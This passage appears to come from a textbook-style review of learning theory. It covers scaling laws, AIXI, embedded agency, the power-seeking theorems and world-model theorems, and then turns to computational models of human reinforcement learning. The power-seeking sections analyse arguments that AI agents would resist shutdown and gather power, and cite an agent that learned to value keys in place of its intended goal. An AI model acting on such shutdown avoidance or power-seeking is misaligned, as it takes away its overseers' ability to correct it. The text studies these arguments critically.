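### Theories built on measured regularities

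Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts what usually happens in training, even if it gives no guarantees for the worst case. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, where Kepler described the planets' orbits long before Newton derived them. Their main example of a regularity that has been observed but not yet derived is the neural scaling law. A language model's loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words that actually come next. For networks of one general design, the loss on new data falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation used in training. If the exponent for data were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the loss by about 21 per cent, whatever the starting amount.

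Researchers find these exponents by training networks of different sizes and fitting a line to the results. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the design of the network. Some proposed explanations are based on the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and others on the idea that tasks are made up of many skills, some needed far more often than others. Without an agreed explanation, a developer who uses the line to plan a model a hundred times larger assumes that the line stays straight, and can test this only by building the model.

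Theorists have got further in explaining another regularity. In basic gradient descent, each training step moves the weights downhill on the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate η. Researchers noticed that the steepest curvature of the loss tends to increase during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then stays there. Simple algebra explains part of this. In a valley with constant curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If η = 0.1 and c = 21, the factor is −1.1, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other and end up further from the bottom each time. This happens whenever c is above 20, which is 2/η. In a real network, these growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. Theorists have explained the initial increase in curvature only for simplified networks.

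In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) assume that images, text and other natural data have far fewer underlying dimensions than their raw form suggests, and that learning means finding and compressing this structure. From this they derive layered networks, including a version of the transformer, in which each layer carries out one step of the compression. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, their approach makes the learner's success depend on what the world is like, but it proposes a specific structure that researchers can look for in the data.

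Scaling laws and most of these bounds concern a network's average performance on data like its training data. Two networks with the same loss can make different mistakes, and if they control agents, those agents can act differently in situations that were absent from training.

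## Theorems about ideal and very capable agents

Theorists who can't predict how one network will differ from another can still try to prove something about every agent that performs well enough, however it is built. Three such results have strongly influenced AI safety research. The first defines an agent that acts as well as possible in an unknown world, the second describes which actions are best for most goals, and the third shows what a versatile agent must have learned. The proofs are sound, but what each result implies about real machines depends largely on one assumption.

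### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and described it at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, not a program that anyone can run. At each step t it takes an action a_t, then receives an observation o_t and a reward r_t, and it aims for the highest total reward up to a last step m. It treats the world as an unknown computer program q, which takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards. Its prior, which Hutter took from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. AIXI then chooses

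a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t, r_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m, r_m} (r_t + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program that would produce the whole sequence of observations and rewards in response to those actions. The other sums average over the possible observations and rewards, and each "max" assumes the agent will also choose the best action later. AIXI learns by dropping the programs that contradict its history.

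Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit the history so far, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The left lever gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right lever gives 0 under the 20-bit program and 10 under the 23-bit program. The shorter program has 2^3 = 8 times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The expected reward is 1 for the left lever and 10/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever.

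This prior limits how often AIXI can predict badly. If a 1,000-bit program generates the world, that program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), so the probability AIXI gives to the true sequence of events never falls below that weight. Each time AIXI gives the event that happens next a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. That can happen at most 1,000 times, however long AIXI runs.

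The guarantee covers only the consequences of actions that AIXI takes. A program's length depends on the programming language, and although evidence eventually outweighs the choice of language for prediction, that choice may always matter for action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter designed languages in which the shortest programs describe a trap. The agent receives normal rewards while it follows some fixed routine, such as always pulling the left lever, but after its first departure it never receives any reward again. An AIXI that uses such a language sticks to the routine as long as it yields a little reward, so it never finds out that the trap isn't there, even though its prior covers every computable world.

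Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable world and better in some. Leike and Hutter later showed that this holds for every agent, including one that always pulls the left lever. Whether AIXI acts sensibly therefore depends on the language that defines its prior, and the theory does not specify which language to use.

AIXI also needs unlimited computation. Checking whether a program fits the history requires running it, but some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs up to l bits long and limits how long each can run. Its computing time per action grows in proportion to 2^l, which is about 10^301 for 1,000-bit programs. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that considers a much narrower class of worlds. It learned to play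 noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

### Agents inside the world they model

Nothing in AIXI's world can affect the computation that chooses its actions. AIXI can learn that damage to a certain box tends to precede low rewards, but none of its hypotheses describes the box as running that computation. Its hypotheses are also all computable, while AIXI is not, so if its world contains AIXI itself or another AIXI, none of its hypotheses is true.

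In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare an agent of this kind to someone playing a video game, who sees the whole game from outside and acts on it through a controller. A real agent is more like a character in the game. It is smaller than the world it has to model and made of the same material, and other things in the world can damage or copy it. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems into four groups: how to evaluate actions the agent will not take, how to model a world that contains the agent, how to build or become a more capable agent that keeps the same aims, and how to stop parts of an agent from working against the whole.

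The first group includes a puzzle about an agent that can read its own program. The agent must take either a $5 or a $10 note, and it decides by searching for proofs about the outcome of each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, so it takes the $5. The proved statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Results about self-reference show that some agents of this design find such a proof. AIXI avoids the puzzle because its actions come from outside the world it reasons about, so it can freely suppose any of them.

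*Embedded Agency* mostly catalogues problems, and how much they matter depends on the task. In a bandit task, the separation between agent and world is a harmless idealisation, because pressing a key doesn't rewire the person pressing it. For an AI agent that can edit files on the computer it runs on, the separation is false, which could change the conclusions.

Researchers have since dropped some of AIXI's assumptions one at a time. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues defined logical induction for a reasoner that has not yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows. As Levine describes it, the reasoner gives each mathematical statement a price, like a stock, while a slow process proves more of the statements. The prices must prevent any fast trading program from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Levine also describes agents that avoid exact Bayesian updating,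 which requires a sum over every possible state of the world. These agents consider only a simple family of beliefs and adopt the one closest to the right answer.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano (2015) addressed the problem of other agents by giving their agents a "reflective oracle", a device that can tell whether a program is more likely than some threshold to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold, which prevents paradoxes. Agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. But no computer can implement the oracle exactly, and a logical inductor, though computable, is far too slow to use. These theories make milder idealisations than the ones they replace, but none yet models a machine that somebody could build.

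### Why most goals favour keeping options open

AIXI receives its rewards from outside, and the theory doesn't restrict what they are for. Some researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because staying switched on and acquiring resources would be useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim.

Suppose a robot can turn left, where someone switches it off (outcome A), or right, where it can choose among three other final outcomes, B, C and D. If its utilities for all four are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Turning right is therefore optimal with probability 3/4. If the right turn led to 100 outcomes, the probability would be 100/101.

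Turner and colleagues did not need to assume that utilities are drawn independently. Any four different utilities, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest falls on the right in 18 of them. In the general proof, whenever A, on the left, is the best outcome, swapping its utility with that of B, on the right, gives a robot that should turn right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left. The theorem extends this argument to environments with chance events and repeated choices, provided that the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other.

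Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over a range of possible goals. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, turning left gives the robot an average of 0.5, while turning right gives it 0.75 because it can choose the best of three outcomes. Most goals usually favour moving to a more powerful state, but the researchers constructed an environment in which doing so is a detour for most goals.

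The result also requires foresight. If going right leads first to a junction, and the robot cares only about its reward at the next step, neither direction has an advantage. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, Turner and colleagues concluded that most goals make it optimal to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, a player that dies is stuck in one final state, while a survivor can still reach thousands. Being switched off is unattractive in these models only because it is one option against many, so the same theorem applies to any other single state in which an agent could remain for ever, such as standing in the middle of a room.

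### What "most" means

The figure of 3/4 depends on treating all the rearrangements as equally likely. Training is meant to make some of them much more likely than others. One simple way to represent training that favours A is to draw A's utility k times and keep the highest draw, while drawing the utility of each of the other three outcomes once. A is then the best outcome with probability k/(k + 3).

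| Assumption about the utilities | Probability that turning right is optimal |
|---|---|
| All four drawn in the same way | 75% |
| A gets the best of 3 draws | 50% |
| A gets the best of 27 draws | 10% |
| B gets the best of 27 draws | 97% |
| B, C and D always have equal utility | 50% |

Training can thus reverse or strengthen the conclusion, depending on which outcome it favours. The last row shows that the result also depends on how finely the theorist divides the world, because B, C and D count as one outcome if the robot doesn't care about the differences between them. The result depends, too, on attaching utility to states of the world rather than to whole histories. In the standard formalism, a robot that has been switched off goes on choosing actions that have no effect. If it has three actions, three histories follow a left turn and three follow a right turn. Giving all six independent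 utilities would lower the probability to 50 per cent.

In the original paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledged its main gap, which is that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and designers usually try to specify a good reward. They thought specifying one might still be hard. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removed the other weakness, the assumption that agents act optimally. Its theorem requires only that a change of setting can redirect the agent. One example is a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It optimises nothing, yet it chooses B under five of the six settings. The conclusion is still about most settings, and the theorem does not determine which setting training will produce.

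Turner later severely criticized how people apply these results, including how he had applied them himself. He now calls both papers irrelevant counting arguments and regrets spending thousands of hours on such theorems. One of his reasons is that developers use reward to adjust a network's parameters during training, which doesn't imply that the trained network has reward as its goal. The best policy for a reward function may therefore differ greatly from what training on it produces.

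His other reason is that counting arguments predict badly elsewhere in machine learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get nearly every other sum wrong, but networks trained this way learn to add. Training therefore finds a very unusual sample of the functions that fit. This is a good objection to inferring that a trained agent will probably behave in some way because most goals would lead to that behaviour, though it is no reason to expect training to favour harmless goals. Turner still thinks the theorems contain something interesting about agents that plan with goals of their own.

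### From useful to likely

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people discussing AI risk often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, the second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and the third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the usual evidence supports the first. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

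A defender of the theorems can reply that caring about others is just another part of a utility function, and that a random utility function is unlikely to include it. This is correct, but the argument then depends on what training produces. Thorstad grants that trained systems sometimes acquire unintended goals. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, and collected them instead of opening chests. He doubts that such errors will become as large as the argument requires, because the clearest examples come from simple systems. As evidence, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real opportunities. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments are another reason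 for caution, because models' stated preferences had no effect on their effort.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he doubts the arguments that competition will produce such agents. He also assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change the probability of a utility function, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent cares about something. He defines power as the range of lotteries that the agent can bring about.

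If one option allows every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger option. If that option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. With a little idealisation, survival and free information count as power in this sense, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and one that learns something can ignore it.

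Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict these choices. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have one of two kinds of control. With the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

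| The agent's utilities | Expected utility, removing one outcome | Expected utility, raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Neither kind of control is simply more power. To predict which kind an agent will choose, we need to know what sort of utility function it is likely to have, even if we don't know which outcomes it likes.

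Tarsney finds an important exception, which is that the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would attract almost every agent in his model. The theory therefore predicts more about an AI system with a good chance of overwhelming power than about one competing with many others of similar strength. His definition of power also allows several agents to have it at once. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would all defer to whoever speaks first, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents with conflicting aims would be more likely to gain power at one another's expense, but neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues work out when seeking power means taking it from others.

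### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from what agents can do, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern what agents want. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either make a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

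An agent counts as general if, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80 per cent of the time. Unlike the theorems on preferences, this definition does not require the agent to be rational in any other way.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices for different goals can work out the environment's probabilities. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability p. The agent presses a red or blue button, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than r times. Its choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely. If p is 0.7, a perfect agent presses blue when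 r = 6, because the chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent. It presses red when r = 7, because the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. An observer who sees this switch can infer that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

An imperfect agent may switch in a slightly different place, so the estimate is less exact. For an action that leads to a given state with probability P, the error is at most

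√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 7.5 percentage points. With P = 0.01 it is 1.5 points, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still count as general.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the agent is competent across all these goals. Many of the goals are in effect bets on the environment's probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that bets well on all of them must encode those probabilities in its policy. Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents with only one-step goals, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target next, but not how likely.

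Real agents can be good at some goals and bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and real agents seldom face a complete and fixed list of states. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven competence by deriving guarantees only for the transitions on which an agent performs well.

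*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state and choose partly at random. For agents that act at random, δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could pass the test by tossing a coin between the two buttons, without knowing anything. The extension has the odd consequence that even an agent that sees nothing must know the environment's probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no deadline, so after the first press the agent can meet them by wandering at random, even without noticing that it has. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing the probabilities, and a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

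The word "contain" in the original title is also easy to misread. The proof shows that an observer could compute the probabilities from the agent's policy, but not that the agent stores them in a recognisable form or plans with them. Even a very long table of good responses would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues make the same point about planning, and Levine makes a similar one about an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, in which the agent must cope with changes to how its environment works. A thermostat can't do this, because if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill a room that is already cold. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need to know what causes what.

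The theorem also applies only to agents that are already competent. A learner new to an environment does not meet the definition, and the theorem implies nothing about how or how quickly it will learn. But the theorem does imply that if the probabilities are too hard to learn, no training method will produce an agent with this kind of generality.

### The case for idealised theorems

Turner initially defended his work as the natural first step, arguing that a physicist can start with a spherical cow and then ask which differences from real cows matter. A critic answered that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would need infinite computation, so it is a different kind of thing from a trained agent, rather than a simplified version of one, and happens to look similar in very simple cases. Nobody knows the best policy for StarCraft, for example, but people can still make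 useful predictions about programs that play it. Turner later wrote that he had been wrong to disagree.

A better defence is that a theorem's conditions are explicit, so people can check them and try to change them. Hutter's definition of AIXI was precise enough for Leike and Hutter to prove that the choice of programming language could ruin its behaviour, which would have been hard to discover from an informal description of an ideally intelligent agent. Developers can likewise break the conditions of the power-seeking theorems by training an agent to favour being switched off when asked, or to care only about the near future. Tarsney compares his own results to the theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Information almost always takes some time, effort or money to get, but the theorem is still useful when it takes little.

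This defence works only if people state the theorem's conditions along with its conclusion. The theorem that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown is about equally weighted rearrangements in certain environments. Predicting that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

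## Fitting hand-built learning models to behaviour

The models psychologists fit to choices usually combine a version of the delta rule with a rule for choosing. These reinforcement-learning (RL) models often fit very well, but several recent studies suggest that they can do so even when a quite different process produced the choices.

### From candidate rules to a winner

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate the standard procedure with two slot machines. One pays out on 20 per cent of plays and the other on 80 per cent. The participant doesn't know this and plays 1,000 times. The researcher first writes down some rules that the participant might be following:

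| Candidate | What it does | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random responding | Presses buttons at random, perhaps favouring one | 1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats a choice that paid and drops one that didn't, with some random choices | 1 |
| Delta rule | Estimates each machine's value from its rewards | 2 |
| Choice kernel | Tracks how often it has recently chosen each machine, and tends to repeat itself | 2 |
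| Delta rule and choice kernel | Adds the two together | 4 |

Random responding is a useful candidate because it picks out participants who have stopped paying attention.

Most researchers turn the delta rule's values into choices with the softmax rule, which gives option k the probability

P(k) = exp(βQ_k) / Σ_i exp(βQ_i)

When β is 0 the choices are random, and as β increases the agent more reliably picks the option it values most. If two machines have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent picks the better one 73 per cent of the time with β = 5 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 20. Buchanan and Foster used the same formula for language models, with 1/τ in place of β.

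The researcher then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a participant picks the left machine and wins, picks it again and loses, then switches to the right. Both values start at 0, with β = 2 and α = 0.5, so the first choice has a probability of 0.5. The win raises the left machine's value to 0.5, which gives the second choice a probability of 0.73. The loss lowers the value to 0.25, which gives the switch a probability of 0.38. The likelihood of these parameters is the probability of the whole sequence, 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.38 = 0.14. With the same β, it is 0.13 for α = 0.1 and 0.20 for α = 0.9, so these three choices favour a high learning rate. A computer does the same calculation for hundreds of choices and searches for the α and β that give the highest likelihood.

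A model with more parameters can fit more of the chance patterns in the data, so researchers penalise flexibility when they compare models. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the model's maximum likelihood. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter has to make the data at least e ≈ 2.7 times as probable to justify its inclusion. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of choices. With 1,000 choices, the extra parameter has to make the data about 32 times as probable, so the two criteria can favour different models. Both criteria compare only the models that researchers have written down, which is one reason some researchers now use neural networks to estimate how much a hand-built model has missed.

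### Checks on the winner

Different parameters can predict nearly the same choices. After one win, a machine that started at 0 has a value of α, and the next choice depends only on β × α. A learner with α = 0.1 and β = 10 then has the same choice probabilities as one with α = 0.5 and β = 2. After two wins in a row, β times the machine's value is 1.9 for the first learner and 1.5 for the second, so a longer record can separate them, but researchers have to check that the record is long enough. In parameter recovery, they simulate participants with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices, and check whether the estimates match the known values. In model recovery, they simulate data from each candidate model and check whether model comparison selects the model that produced the data.

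Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, recommend doing this before collecting any data, while the task can still be changed. They also point out that the model that wins a comparison may still be a poor one. To find out, the researcher has to simulate each fitted model and check whether it produces the behaviour under study. A model that cannot is wrong, however well it scored against the others.

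In one example from Palminteri and colleagues, people saw up to 16 tilted patterns in a row and judged which of two categories the patterns came from. People's choices in this task are more variable than they should be. One model attributes this to error in the final response, and another to a small error in processing each pattern. Each model has a single noise parameter, so a penalty for flexibility can't separate them. But in simulations, the response error stays the same size however long the sequence is, while the processing errors add up. People's choices became more variable with longer sequences, which rules out the first model. Palminteri and colleagues regard only this rejection as definitive, since later experiments might reject the surviving model too.

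Palminteri and colleagues surveyed about 300 studies published since 2009 in prominent journals and found that as many as 82 per cent of those with computational models reported no simulations.

### The dopamine evidence

The delta rule had an advantage over other candidates because researchers seemed to have found it in the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared a version of it with recordings from dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' midbrains. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the cells fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

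The same pattern follows from a delta rule that estimates all the reward still to come. Its prediction error is the reward just received, plus the reward now expected later, minus the reward the animal expected a moment before. An unexpected light that signals one unit of juice raises the expectation from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice arrives, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

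There is also causal evidence. *Worth the work?*, a study of how monkeys weigh effort against reward, cites experiments in which researchers enhanced or reduced the prediction errors by using light to control dopamine cells, which changed how the animals learned about rewards. One equation thus seemed to connect a type of brain cell with learning and choice, and many researchers came to treat a well-fitting RL model as a description of what the brain was doing.

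Brain imaging soon complicated this account. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) scanned people during a task that separates simple reward learning from planning. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, to follow only the prediction errors of simple reward learning. The activity also reflected predictions that require planning, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. A later analysis, which corrected what its designers saw as flaws in such studies, found no sign in that region of prediction errors from simple reward learning. Dopamine may well carry a prediction error, but that wouldn't establish which process computes the prediction or whether that process controls a particular choice.

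### Repeated mistakes under memory load

Someone who presses a key and learns that it was correct can remember it the next time. Fitting an RL model with no memory component to this behaviour gives a very high learning rate. In 2012 Anne Collins, who co-wrote the ten rules, helped to design a task that separates remembering from incremental learning. In each block, people see between two and six new pictures and learn which of three keys goes with each. The feedback is truthful, and each picture comes up 10 to 15 times, mixed in with the others. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time, works well with two pictures and badly with six. A delta rule keeps a separate value for every combination of picture and key, so the number of pictures does not affect its learning.

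The model introduced with the task combines working memory with a slow delta rule. Working memory stores the latest outcome for each picture perfectly but soon loses it, and the delta rule makes up for what is lost. If working memory has room for three pictures, it has half as much influence in a block of six pictures as in a block of three. The model reproduced people's learning curves, which rose almost at once with two pictures and gradually with six. This result seemed a clear success for RL, once memory was taken into account.

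Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested it again on seven datasets with 594 people. Six of them, with 560 people, used the task just described. These six included 300 people aged 8 to 30 and 49 patients with schizophrenia. Collins examined which wrong key people pressed. If the middle key is correct for the cat, the left-hand and right-hand keys are both wrong. Someone who has tried the left-hand key and learned from the result should be more likely to press the right-hand key the next time they get the cat wrong. For every mistake, Collins therefore counted how often the person had made that mistake before with that picture, and how often they had made the other one.

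With few pictures, people mostly avoided the mistakes they had made before. This tendency weakened as the number of pictures rose, and it disappeared in blocks of six pictures in four of the five datasets that had them. In two datasets it reversed late in learning: with many pictures, people tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often before.

None of the mixtures of working memory and RL that Collins tried could reproduce this. Making the delta rule ignore negative feedback isn't enough, because working memory guides some choices even with six pictures, so the model still avoids old mistakes too well. Adding enough random choices to hide this avoidance would make the model far less accurate than people were. To match the data, the slow process has to make people more likely to repeat keys they have already pressed, including the wrong ones.

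Collins got this effect by replacing the reward in the delta rule with a constant 1:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key, and it grows each time the person presses that key for that picture, whatever the result. Suppose the left key's value and strength both start at 1/3, and α = 0.1. If the person presses the left key and it is wrong, a delta rule lowers its value to 0.30, while this rule raises its strength to 0.40. Collins calls the process habit-like. It differs from a mere tendency to press the same key twice running, which all the models she compared already included.

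The mixture of working memory and habit had the best average AIC in all six datasets, and it was the only main candidate to match the pattern of mistakes. It had seven parameters, as did several of the RL mixtures, so extra flexibility probably doesn't explain its better fit. In the seventh dataset, 34 people received positive feedback for the right key on only 92 or 77 per cent of trials, depending on the block. This gave them a good reason to average over many outcomes, as a delta rule does, but the mixture of working memory and habit again fitted best.

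### Why earlier fits missed it

On its own, the habit process can't learn which key is right, because it strengthens whatever the person does. Memory helps by making good choices more common. Suppose someone remembers recent wins and so picks the better of two slot machines on seven of ten plays. With α = 0.1 and both strengths starting at 0, the habit process ends up with a strength of 0.52 for the better machine and 0.27 for the other. If the machines pay out on 80 and 20 per cent of plays, a delta rule that saw the same choices would have average values of 0.42 and 0.05, so both processes favour the same machine. In Collins's simulations of such a task, the habit process performed at chance on its own, but came to resemble an RL learner when memory had half the control.

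Many of the experiments that supported RL had only two options, one right and one wrong. Researchers therefore could not compare two kinds of mistake, and the option people chose most was usually also the one that had been rewarded most. Earlier comparisons of mixtures for the picture task used three keys, but the slow part of the model was normally some form of delta rule, and learning curves could not reveal the problem because all the versions reproduced them. The published model also had a parameter for how strongly people learn from negative feedback. Its fitted values suggested that people learned less from errors than from successes, but this was probably because the model lacked a process.

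RL may still play a role, and Collins concedes parts of the case for it. A model that combines working memory, habit and RL also reproduces the pattern of mistakes. It scored worse once she had penalised its extra parameters, but that doesn't show that RL is absent. The brain may also learn values that contribute little to choices in this task. Truthful feedback might also discourage people from using RL, though Collins thinks this is unlikely because researchers usually assume that RL runs automatically.

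A defender could also object to the labels. In the version with unreliable feedback, the "working memory" part of the winning model is itself a delta rule, with forgetting and less influence when there are more pictures. So the defender could say Collins has found that human RL is fast, prone to forgetting and limited in capacity. Collins doubts this because people tested long after learning, when working memory can't help, choose according to what they learned slowly. But those choices also fit standard RL accounts, so they don't settle the matter. The disagreement is partly about what to call RL, but her evidence against the slow delta rule that most researchers had in mind is strong, at least in this task.

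### One learning rate, three tasks

Even when an RL model is the best available, its parameters may not mean what they appear to. Some developmental studies have reported that learning rates rise with age, others that they fall, and others that they reach a peak or a low point in adolescence. The studies used different people and different tasks, so it was hard to know why they disagreed. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave three tasks to the same 291 people, aged 8 to 30, in a single session. In one, four butterflies each preferred one of two flowers, and choosing the preferred flower was rewarded 70 per cent of the time. In another, one of two boxes held a coin on 75 per cent of trials, and the good box changed without warning. The third was the task with pictures and keys, with up to five pictures.

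| Average fitted value | Butterflies | Boxes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a success | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after a failure | 0 (fixed) | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. With the boxes, the learning rate after a failure fell to a low point at about 13 to 15, but with the pictures it rose into early adulthood. This difference makes sense because a failure with the pictures always means that the key was wrong, whereas the good box is empty a quarter of the time, so it helps to ignore some failures with the boxes. A researcher who had used only one of these tasks could have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how teenagers learn from failure.

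Poor estimation could have caused the disagreement, so Eckstein and colleagues ran a recovery check by simulating people who had the same parameters in all three tasks and fitting them in the same way. The method detected the agreement between tasks in the simulated people, and real people showed significantly less of it for most parameters. Choices did become less random with age in every task, and learning rates after a success rose. But someone's learning rate with the boxes did not predict their learning rate with the pictures, and the learning rate with the butterflies was related to working memory capacity in the picture task, so it probably measured memory as well.

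One reply is that a good learner should change its learning rate to suit the task, as the Kalman filter does when rewards drift faster. People may have been doing this with the boxes. This defends the delta rule, but it undermines the practice of treating a fitted learning rate as a trait that a person carries from one task to another, as studies of age and mental illness often do. The picture task raises a further doubt, because Collins, who was also on this team, later included its data in her study of mistakes. The 0.07 in the table may therefore describe how fast a habit grows.

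### A wrong picture of the task

The errors described so far are the researcher's, such as choosing the wrong process or reading too much into a parameter. A model can also fail because the participant misunderstands the experiment. The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues used in the scanner, is now a standard way to separate model-free learning, which strengthens actions that led to reward, from model-based learning, which plans using knowledge of how the task works.

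Each trial of the two-step task starts with a choice between two symbols. The left symbol leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue one otherwise, and the right symbol does the reverse. The participant then makes another choice on that screen, which may win a reward. Suppose someone picks left, lands on the less likely blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to pick left again, because left was followed by a reward. A model-based learner, which plans ahead, will tend to switch to right, because right leads to the blue screen more often. Researchers fit a weight between 0 for purely model-free choices and 1 for purely model-based ones. The fitted weight usually falls in between, and researchers commonly interpret this to mean that both systems operate in parallel.

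*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare began to doubt this. In one of their own experiments, rewards affected participants' choices in a way that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave reasons for what happened in the task, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

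In a 2018 poster with the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare compared 45 people who had heard a story about magic carpets or spaceships with people from earlier studies:

| Group | People | Median model-based weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original study by Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 |
| A larger study with abstract instructions | 206 | 0.27 |
| Magic carpets | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceships | 24 | 0.79 |

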